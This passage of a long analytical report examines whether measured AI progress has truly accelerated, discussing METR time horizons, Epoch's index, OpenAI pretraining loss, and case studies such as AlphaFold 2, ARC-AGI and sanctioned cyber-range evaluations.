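| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | Not tested |

The people METR timed took more than eight times as long as METR's figure on the easiest problems, partly because they did not know the code beforehand. They took about as long as expected on the harder ones. Weak models solve mostly the easiest problems, so underestimating those times lowers their horizons. It affects strong models less because their horizons depend more on the harder problems, so the trend starts too low and rises too steeply.

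The horizons of the six models that METR could compare follow this pattern.

| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
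| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The two weakest models' horizons are less than a seventh as long on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's tasks, but o1's is slightly longer. A line fitted to the same six models has a doubling time of about 155 days on METR's tasks and 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison is more informative than comparing 104 days with 70, because the 104-day figure leaves out the 2023 model.

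The first two SWE-bench horizons are also shorter than 3.9 minutes, the lowest time METR assigned to any problem, so they are extrapolations of the fitted curve below the range of the data. If METR had used 32.9 minutes for the easiest group, both horizons would have been roughly eight times as long, about 10 minutes for GPT-4 and 7 for Claude 3 Opus, which is close to the results on METR's own tasks.

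The same correction does not work for every model. Multiplying GPT-4o's horizon by eight would give about 50 minutes, far above its 9 minutes on METR's tasks. A proper correction would also need measured times for the second group, because the easiest group's 32.9 minutes is slightly longer than the 30 minutes METR assumed for the second, supposedly harder group. The 32.9-minute figure comes from just four problems, which took people 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

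Better scaffolds, the software around the models, may also have made the SWE-bench Verified trend steeper. METR took those scores from the benchmark's public results, which come from many teams' agents, but it ran most models on its own tasks in the same simple scaffold. If the teams' scaffolds improved during 2024, part of the rise came from them.

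## Has AI progress sped up since 2024, or has the measurement changed?

Progress in coding and mathematics probably did speed up around the end of 2024, but changes in the tests have made the acceleration look larger than it was. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both start rising faster at about that time. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows no change in trend until early 2026, and it covers only one of the two main stages of training.

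### How METR's new tasks shortened the doubling time

METR has changed its tasks twice in 2026. In January it released Time Horizon 1.1, which dropped some flawed tasks and added longer ones, bringing the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less (METR progress report, 2026). The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

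The doubling time has become shorter with each change.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Version 1.0, longer tasks only, models since 2023 | 172 days | 4.4-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR described progress since 2023 as about 20% faster under version 1.1 than under version 1.0, a difference that comes from the tasks and not the models. The 20% figure implies a doubling time of about 160 days under version 1.0.

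Costa measured the effect of the switch with seven systems that METR had tested on both versions. If $H$ is a system's time horizon, the fitted line is

$$\log_2 H_{1.1} = a + 1.206\,\log_2 H_{1.0}$$

A slope of 1.206 increases the ratios between systems' horizons. If one system's horizon is four times another's on version 1.0, it will be about 5.3 times as long on version 1.1. The doubling time is divided by 1.206, so 160 days becomes 133, close to METR's new figure. A slope of 1 would multiply every horizon by the same factor, moving the trend up or down without making it steeper. An analyst who plotted older models on version 1.0 and newer ones on version 1.1 would see progress speed up by a fifth where the two versions meet, even if it had been steady.

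Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which would turn 160 days into anything from 157 to 115. Leaving out any one system keeps the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result does not depend on any single system. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems.

The steeper trend may still be the more accurate one. If version 1.0 had too few long tasks to separate the strongest models, it made their horizons look closer together than they were, and version 1.1 partly corrected this. In that case METR has revised its estimate of past progress rather than found that progress has sped up. Converted to the old scale, the 131-day doubling time becomes 158 days. Progress since 2023 is then about 1.3 times as fast as the 2019–2025 average, rather than the 1.6 times the table suggests.

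The same caution applies to the November figure. The drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is another speedup of about a fifth, no larger than the effect of the previous change in tasks.

### Tasks that take people longer but are no harder for AI

Time horizons also depend on how human working time relates to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation with a flexible curve $f$, so that the log-odds that model $j$ completes a task of length $t$ are

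$$\alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the same for every model. They fitted this to 26 models and found that $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch like this could make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose difficulty rises by only half a unit in total between 2 and 30 minutes, but by one unit per doubling of task length everywhere else. If models improve by two units a year, they normally double their horizon every six months, but they would cross the flat stretch, almost four doublings, in three months.

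The flat stretch has little effect on METR's chart, because METR estimates ability from tasks lasting between seconds and 30 hours, and the stretch covers a small part of that range. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. In METR's straight-line model, the logarithm of the horizon is ability divided by a constant, so the chart is closer to a plot of ability than of human time. It is therefore more reliable as evidence about the rate of progress than as evidence that a particular model can do ten-minute tasks. Some of the corrected horizons in the 2–15 minute range fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

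Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should stay roughly linear for tasks longer than a day. On a suite of very long tasks, models could seem to improve rapidly if the relation flattens again, or to stall if it steepens.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in all the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

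An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the human times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, which would make recent models' horizons too low and mean that progress is faster than METR reports.

### The top of the suite and Cotra's forecast

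By 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, leaving few hard enough to measure them. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

By a rough calculation, a test with 20 eight-hour tasks can barely detect a doubling of a model's horizon from 16 to 32 hours. If log-odds of success fall by 0.7 each time task length doubles, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a 16-hour horizon will complete 67% of the tasks and one with a 32-hour horizon will complete 80%. The standard error on the first score is about 10 points, close to the 13-point difference between the two.

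Repeated attempts don't help much, because a model tends to fail or succeed at the same tasks every time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%.

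The choice of curve also matters more for the strongest models. METR's original method gives each model its own slope. If a strong model fails a few short tasks, perhaps because they are faulty, its curve becomes flatter and can cross 50% at a much longer task length. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested an alternative that uses one slope for all models. It predicted held-out results better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope limits the effect of a few odd failures, but it assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate for the newest models as for older ones.

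Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a forecast on this scale just before the problem became acute. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon in mid-January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

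Five weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released that model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the horizon seemed to be doubling every two months. One more doubling would reach Cotra's median forecast, with ten months of the year left. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

The result is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its low end was barely above the estimate for the previous model. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the rate in version 1.1. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The case for revising the forecast is that the new estimate was high and, independently, the trend since 2023 was already faster than the long-run trend behind the forecast.

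### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from multiple benchmarks. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, relying on models tested on more than one benchmark to make the scores comparable.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on a hard one, and model C scores 73% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is two log-odds units above the easy test's difficulty and two below the hard test's, so the tests are four units apart. C is one unit above the hard test, which puts it five units above A even though they never took the same test. If B had scored 18% on the hard test, C and every later model would move down by half a unit. The real index uses many anchors to keep such errors small.

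In simulations, that paper's method often detected acceleration where there was none. In April 2026 Epoch AI instead took data from 2023 onwards and fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a certain date. It fitted each curve to the earliest part of a series, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

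Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: its own capabilities index, METR's version 1.1 time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fit each of the three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used only version 1.1 of METR's series, so a switch between versions cannot explain the speed-up in time horizons.

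Epoch AI also checked whether the apparent speed-up came from companies releasing models more often. More frequent releases put more points on the recent, steep part of a chart, which gives that part more weight in the fit. Epoch AI removed this effect by interpolating values for the days between releases, and its conclusions held. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data support a speed-up but don't show how large it is or how it will continue.

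The index also shows that laboratories sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the frontier's slope rose in 2024 mainly because OpenAI's did. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too. On this account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so overall progress is not four times as fast as before.

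METR found something similar with Anthropic's own index, AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI assistance probably accounted for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning roughly a year after OpenAI did. Both explanations treat the change as real, but they lead to different forecasts, because AI assistance could keep growing as models improve, while a new training method is adopted only once.

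### Could both series share one artefact?

One objection is that the time horizon and the Epoch index could agree because they have the same fault. Benchmark scores are good evidence of which model is better but poor evidence of how much better. If true ability rises through 1, 2, 3 and 4, a scale that squares it will give 1, 4, 9 and 16, which ranks every model correctly but shows an acceleration that didn't happen. People also design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, and companies train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Two series built from such tests could both steepen in 2024 even if the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed.

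The sources are also less varied than they look. In Costa's audit, 73% of the quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme, and the whole collection had only the diversity of fewer than two equally represented sources.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends bent at different times, which counts against one version of this objection. If the scale itself were distorted at some level of ability, each company's trend should bend when its models reach that level. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a capability score of 127 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same period, scores 130 on Epoch's scale. Anthropic's models were therefore at about the same level as OpenAI's when OpenAI's trend bent, but Anthropic's trend stayed straight for another year. The data are sparse, but a fault in the scale alone would not easily produce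 this pattern.

The dates do not rule out an artefact of training. If OpenAI began to train heavily on benchmark-like tasks in 2024 and Anthropic did so in 2025, their models' scores on the index would start rising faster at different times, and some of the gain might not carry over to other work.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives some support to this concern. Models must write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted their results best. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

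METR's newer tasks also suggest uneven progress. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. These results don't show how fast models are improving, though, because the tasks are too new to have earlier scores for comparison.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This comparison covers only four months and uses inferred rather than measured horizons,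 but it is a reason not to assume that progress on real work has sped up as much as progress on benchmarks.

The same record could instead reflect two waves of progress, one driven by pretraining and the other by reasoning training, each following an S-curve. Total progress speeds up when the second wave begins and slows when both flatten. Data that stop midway through the second curve give little indication of where it will level off, so the two waves look much like a lasting acceleration.

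### Pretraining loss as a check

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of 200,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.2. Even a slight improvement would lower that number, so the kind of left-censoring that affects benchmarks cannot occur.

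*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure for AI developers. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which they had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to these results. On those lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gives to the right token grew by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

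This is strong evidence that something changed at OpenAI in 2026, but it does not confirm the acceleration of 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training. The clearest case is Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A flat loss curve in 2024 is therefore compatible with a real speed-up if it came from reinforcement learning.

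The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while the Epoch index and another index, MCI, do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures prediction one token at a time, so it could miss differences in how much models gain from long answers. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

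A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also have distorted the loss record. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss of an equally good model rises from 0.50 to 0.56. That increase would cancel two and a half years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected switch in 2024 could therefore make the early part of the trend too flat and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could not produce a steep fall two years later.

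The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this. The sample contains only code, so if OpenAI's newer models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on this sample would fall faster than their loss on text in general.

Even if the measurements are sound, the steep part may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model that appeared around March 2026. The kink would then reflect OpenAI catching up. GPT-4.5 partly fits this account. Mowshowitz notes that it has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released it in early 2025, so the company could already reach that level with a larger model a year before the supposed break. If gw is right, the fall in loss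 should slow once OpenAI has caught up, and laboratories that never stalled should show no similar kink. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve, so the shape of its trend can be compared with OpenAI's, though the exact values cannot.

### What a late start can explain

The zeros that flatten the start of a late-starting trend cannot explain the change in 2024, because scores were well above the floor by then. GPT-4 completed 23% of HCAST tasks in 2023, and the Epoch index rates models using tests on which they got mid-range scores. Both series had improved steadily for more than a year before they sped up. OpenAI's loss record, which has no such floor, also had a slow period before a fast one.

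A late start does affect the baseline. Most of these series begin in 2022 or 2023, so they compare the recent rate with only one or two earlier years. If those years were unusually slow, a return to normal would look like an acceleration, much as Atlantic hurricanes seemed to multiply after a quiet period from the 1960s to the 1980s. METR's extension to 2019 is the best evidence against this. Average growth over the whole period from 2019 was slower than growth since 2023, so there is no sign of an earlier fast period that progress could have returned to. That evidence depends on three old models and a set of very short tasks.

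The change in tasks accounts for nearly half of the gap between METR's rate since 2023 and its 2019–2025 average. The task suite's limits also make the newest time horizons too uncertain to show a further change. Neither factor explains a two- to threefold difference between reasoning and other models within a single version of the test. Reinforcement learning made models improve faster at work a computer can check. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether they also improved faster at other work, because few tests of it go back far enough to show this.

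## How can a real jump be told apart from a late start?

Some sudden rises in capability are real, and four questions help to identify them. Was the test already giving usable scores long before the rise? Do older systems still fail when rerun with current tools? Does the rise remain under finer scoring? Does a separate measure also show it? Most of the answers support a real jump for the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. They are more mixed for OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles and for the models that broke into a simulated company network in 2026.

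### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, research groups in the CASP contest have tried to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes are not yet public, so nobody can look up the answers.

CASP has used much the same main score, GDT, since the late 1990s. GDT averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Because GDT gives partial credit, even poor predictions score well above zero. These are the best group's median scores on the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure to copy.

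| Contest | Best median score |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | Roughly 30 to 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | About 59 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 |

Across all the proteins in the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. CASP's co-founder John Moult considers a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory methods.

Neither a floor nor an S-shaped score curve explains this rise. If we treat GDT as a percentage and convert it to log-odds, moving from 30 to 40 is a gain of 0.4, and the next two contests brought gains of 0.8 and 1.5. Easier proteins can't explain it either, because the other groups in 2020 had the same ones, and AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms while the next best method's was 2.8.

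Another check came from outside the contest. Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen had been unable to interpret its X-ray data on one protein for about a decade. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, the group worked out the structure in half an hour. This is a single case, but X-ray data do not depend on CASP's scoring.

The record is less clear about how abrupt the jump was. CASP takes place every two years, so its results would not show whether DeepMind improved AlphaFold in one step or many small ones between contests.

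### ARC-AGI and the long flat line

François Chollet published ARC-AGI in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, has reported these scores for language models.

| Model | Date | Score |
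|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
| o3, lower compute | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3, higher compute | December 2024 | 87.5% |

ARC Prize first estimated that the lower setting cost about $20 per puzzle. The higher setting used 172 times as much compute, which implies about $3,400 per puzzle, and ARC Prize later raised its estimate to around $30,000. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting.

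ARC-AGI had been available for five years before o3, so the test did not start late. But language models spent most of that time at or near the floor, and their scores were left-censored. A zero on 100 puzzles is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%. GPT-3 could have been just below GPT-4o's level or thousands of times less likely to solve a puzzle, and the chart would look the same. The flat line is therefore very weak evidence of how fast models were approaching the detection limit.

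One experiment showed that GPT-4o could do much better than 5%. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. This method solved just over 40% of the puzzles. o3's 75.7% is a gain of 4.1 log-odds units over GPT-4o's direct answers, but only about 1.5 over Greenblatt's result.

Greenblatt's result is the better guide to when AI systems could first solve many of these puzzles, because it came six months before o3's. But his software did part of the work by checking the programs against the examples, while o3 did not need a scaffold built for these puzzles, so a forecaster interested in what models can do unaided should give o3 credit for that. Programs that weren't language models had been making progress all along. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by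 searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations.

The gain was real but did not carry over to harder puzzles of the same kind. On ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, o3 scored about 3%. Someone who had only ARC-AGI-2 would have dated the onset of this ability well after o3.

### How much compute should an older model get?

A rerun is a fair test only if the older model has enough time and compute to succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from three successive generations with the same scaffold and the same large budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt increased FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the version used had only 12 problems. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million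 added only 0.3 points.

Plotting a model's score against its budget helps to interpret a low score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the failure may come from the budget. If the score has levelled off, a larger budget would probably not have helped, though a different scaffold might. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones, which mostly kept improving. A small fixed budget would therefore have hidden part of the difference between generations.

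McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether newer models solved tasks that older ones could not. They counted a model as able to solve a task if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, so better setups don't explain the whole improvement.

Rerunning the previous model can also show that a striking result is not new. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and concludes that these findings did not mark a new threshold.

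### A simulated network that models solved at the first attempt

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent must break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

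Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The drop in time and cost shows an improvement that the success rate, at 100% for both models, cannot show.

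The range has no results from before these tests, so it cannot show when models became able to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model below the jump, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials but started as if an attacker already had a foothold. This makes the result weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but it does not explain why only Sol failed if all three models had the same advantage.

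Pass-or-fail scoring could make a moderate improvement look like a change from no ability to mastery. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If Sol also had 12 runs, its rate was at most 22%. On an attack with 32 steps, where any failed step ends the run, those rates correspond to 99.2% and 95.4% reliability per step. The difference is less than four percentage points, but errors would be about six times rarer, which is still a large gain. Sol's reliability could also have been much lower than 95.4%.

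AISI's results on an earlier range, The Last Ones, show how much the two kinds of scoring can differ. The range has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished. But this older model already completed 16 steps on average, half the total, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

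The difference could also be due to chance. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes in their 20 runs about one time in ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (a saved version from later in training) finished 6 of 10 attempts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

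Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems and range in difficulty. Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%), a rise of 1.2 log-odds units from a starting point well above the floor. So there was a large improvement between the two models, but Zero Energy alone understates what Sol could do. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so the test is separate from AISI's but not fully independent of the developer.

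AISI's own trend cannot show how large the jump was, because its tasks had become too easy. The trend uses time horizons at an 80% success rate on shorter hacking tasks. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its horizon could be far longer than the suite can measure. The old test was therefore reaching its ceiling while Sol was still at the floor of the new one. A suite with a wider range of task lengths, like the one in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, would leave a smaller gap.

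### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts has studied sudden advances across the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here $y$ is the record's value (or its logarithm, for exponential trends), $t$ is its date and $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year. If a record had been growing by 2 units a year and went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, so $D$ is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if $D$ is at least 10 years and large if $D$ is at least 100. It calls one robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

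AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities, only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs had no substantial discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so its results give at most an upper bound on how common jumps are.

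Many apparent jumps failed the robustness test, and missing early data is one reason. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person per day. Two earlier inventions, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead, but AI Impacts warns that this could easily be because we don't know what came before them. If nobody recorded the gradual improvements of the early 1700s, the first well-documented machine would look like a sudden jump.

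The formula divides by the earlier rate, so a rate close to zero makes any later gain look very large. A series that stays at the floor has a measured rate of zero, so $D$ is infinite. ARC-AGI shows how unstable $D$ is when the earlier rate is just above zero. The table gives the size of o3's jump from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7%, using only GPT-3 and GPT-4o to calculate the earlier rate.

| Scale | Assumed success rate for GPT-3 | Size of the jump |
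|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0% | 56 years |
| Log-odds | 3% | 30 years |
| Log-odds | 1% | 9 years |
| Log-odds | 0.1% | 3.5 years |

All four assumed success rates are compatible with a score of zero on 100 puzzles. Depending on which rate is chosen, o3 was either decades ahead of the trend or less than four years ahead. Ending the earlier series at o1-preview, which scored 18%, instead of at GPT-4o also reduces the figure in the first row from 56 years to 13.

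Even above the floor, a rate of progress estimated from a short record is unreliable. AI Impacts calculates the rate from the first and last points of the earlier trend. If each point has a random error with standard deviation $s$ and the trend covers $T$ years, the standard error of the rate is $\sqrt{2}\,s/T$. If the true rate is one unit a year and $s$ is half a unit, a later gain of five units will usually look like 4.4 to 5.8 years of progress with a ten-year record, but 2.9 to 17 years with a two-year record. For this reason, AI Impacts does not assess a point that has fewer than two others before it.

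A short record can hide a real jump as well as create the appearance of one. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest drew many researchers to deep learning, was not a substantial discontinuity by this measure. But the contest had begun only in 2010, so AlexNet was compared with just two years of data, and progress in those years may have been unusually fast.

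CASP's longer record makes its jump easier to defend, but the jump's exact size depends on which results set the earlier trend. If the best score on the hardest proteins rose from 30 to 40 between 2006 and 2016, or one point a year, the first AlphaFold in 2018 was about 17 years ahead of the trend. At the same rate, AlphaFold 2's further gain of 28 points was 26 years ahead. If the earlier trend includes the 2018 result, the rate rises to 2.4 points a year and the same gain falls just short of the ten-year threshold. Both calculations show far faster progress than in the decade to 2016, but they differ on whether to count one jump or two.

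The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The steamship *Great Eastern*, much larger than any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which grows at an increasing percentage rate.

A related series can stand in for a missing one, as it did for the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, but it had one for the largest Royal Navy warships. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships. The world's largest ship could never have been smaller than the navy's largest, so the overall record could not have been growing much faster than the navy's until then. FrontierCyber could similarly stand in for earlier Zero Energy results if Irregular ran older models on it, because GPT-5.6 Sol already scores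 above the floor there.

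## How can a forecast be corrected for a late start?

A forecaster can often correct for a late start by running older models now, and by treating any scores that are still missing as bounds instead of zeros. An invented example shows how much this matters. Four models released a quarter apart score 3, 8, 20 and 42% on a benchmark, and two models from the quarters just before them each score zero in 100 attempts.

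The gains of 5, 12 and 22 points look like acceleration. A quadratic curve fitted to the four percentages gives 72% for the next quarter and an impossible 110% for the one after. In log-odds the scores are −3.48, −2.44, −1.39 and −0.32, which rise in almost a straight line by about 1.05 a quarter. That line gives 67% and 85% for the next two quarters, and extending it backwards gives 1.1% and 0.4% for the two models that scored zero.

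That pace is realistic. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 0.97 log-odds units a quarter.

The four scores cannot show whether the ability was already growing at this rate before the test could detect it. To find out, a forecaster should first check the records, then make new measurements, and only then fit a curve.

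### Recording why the series begins

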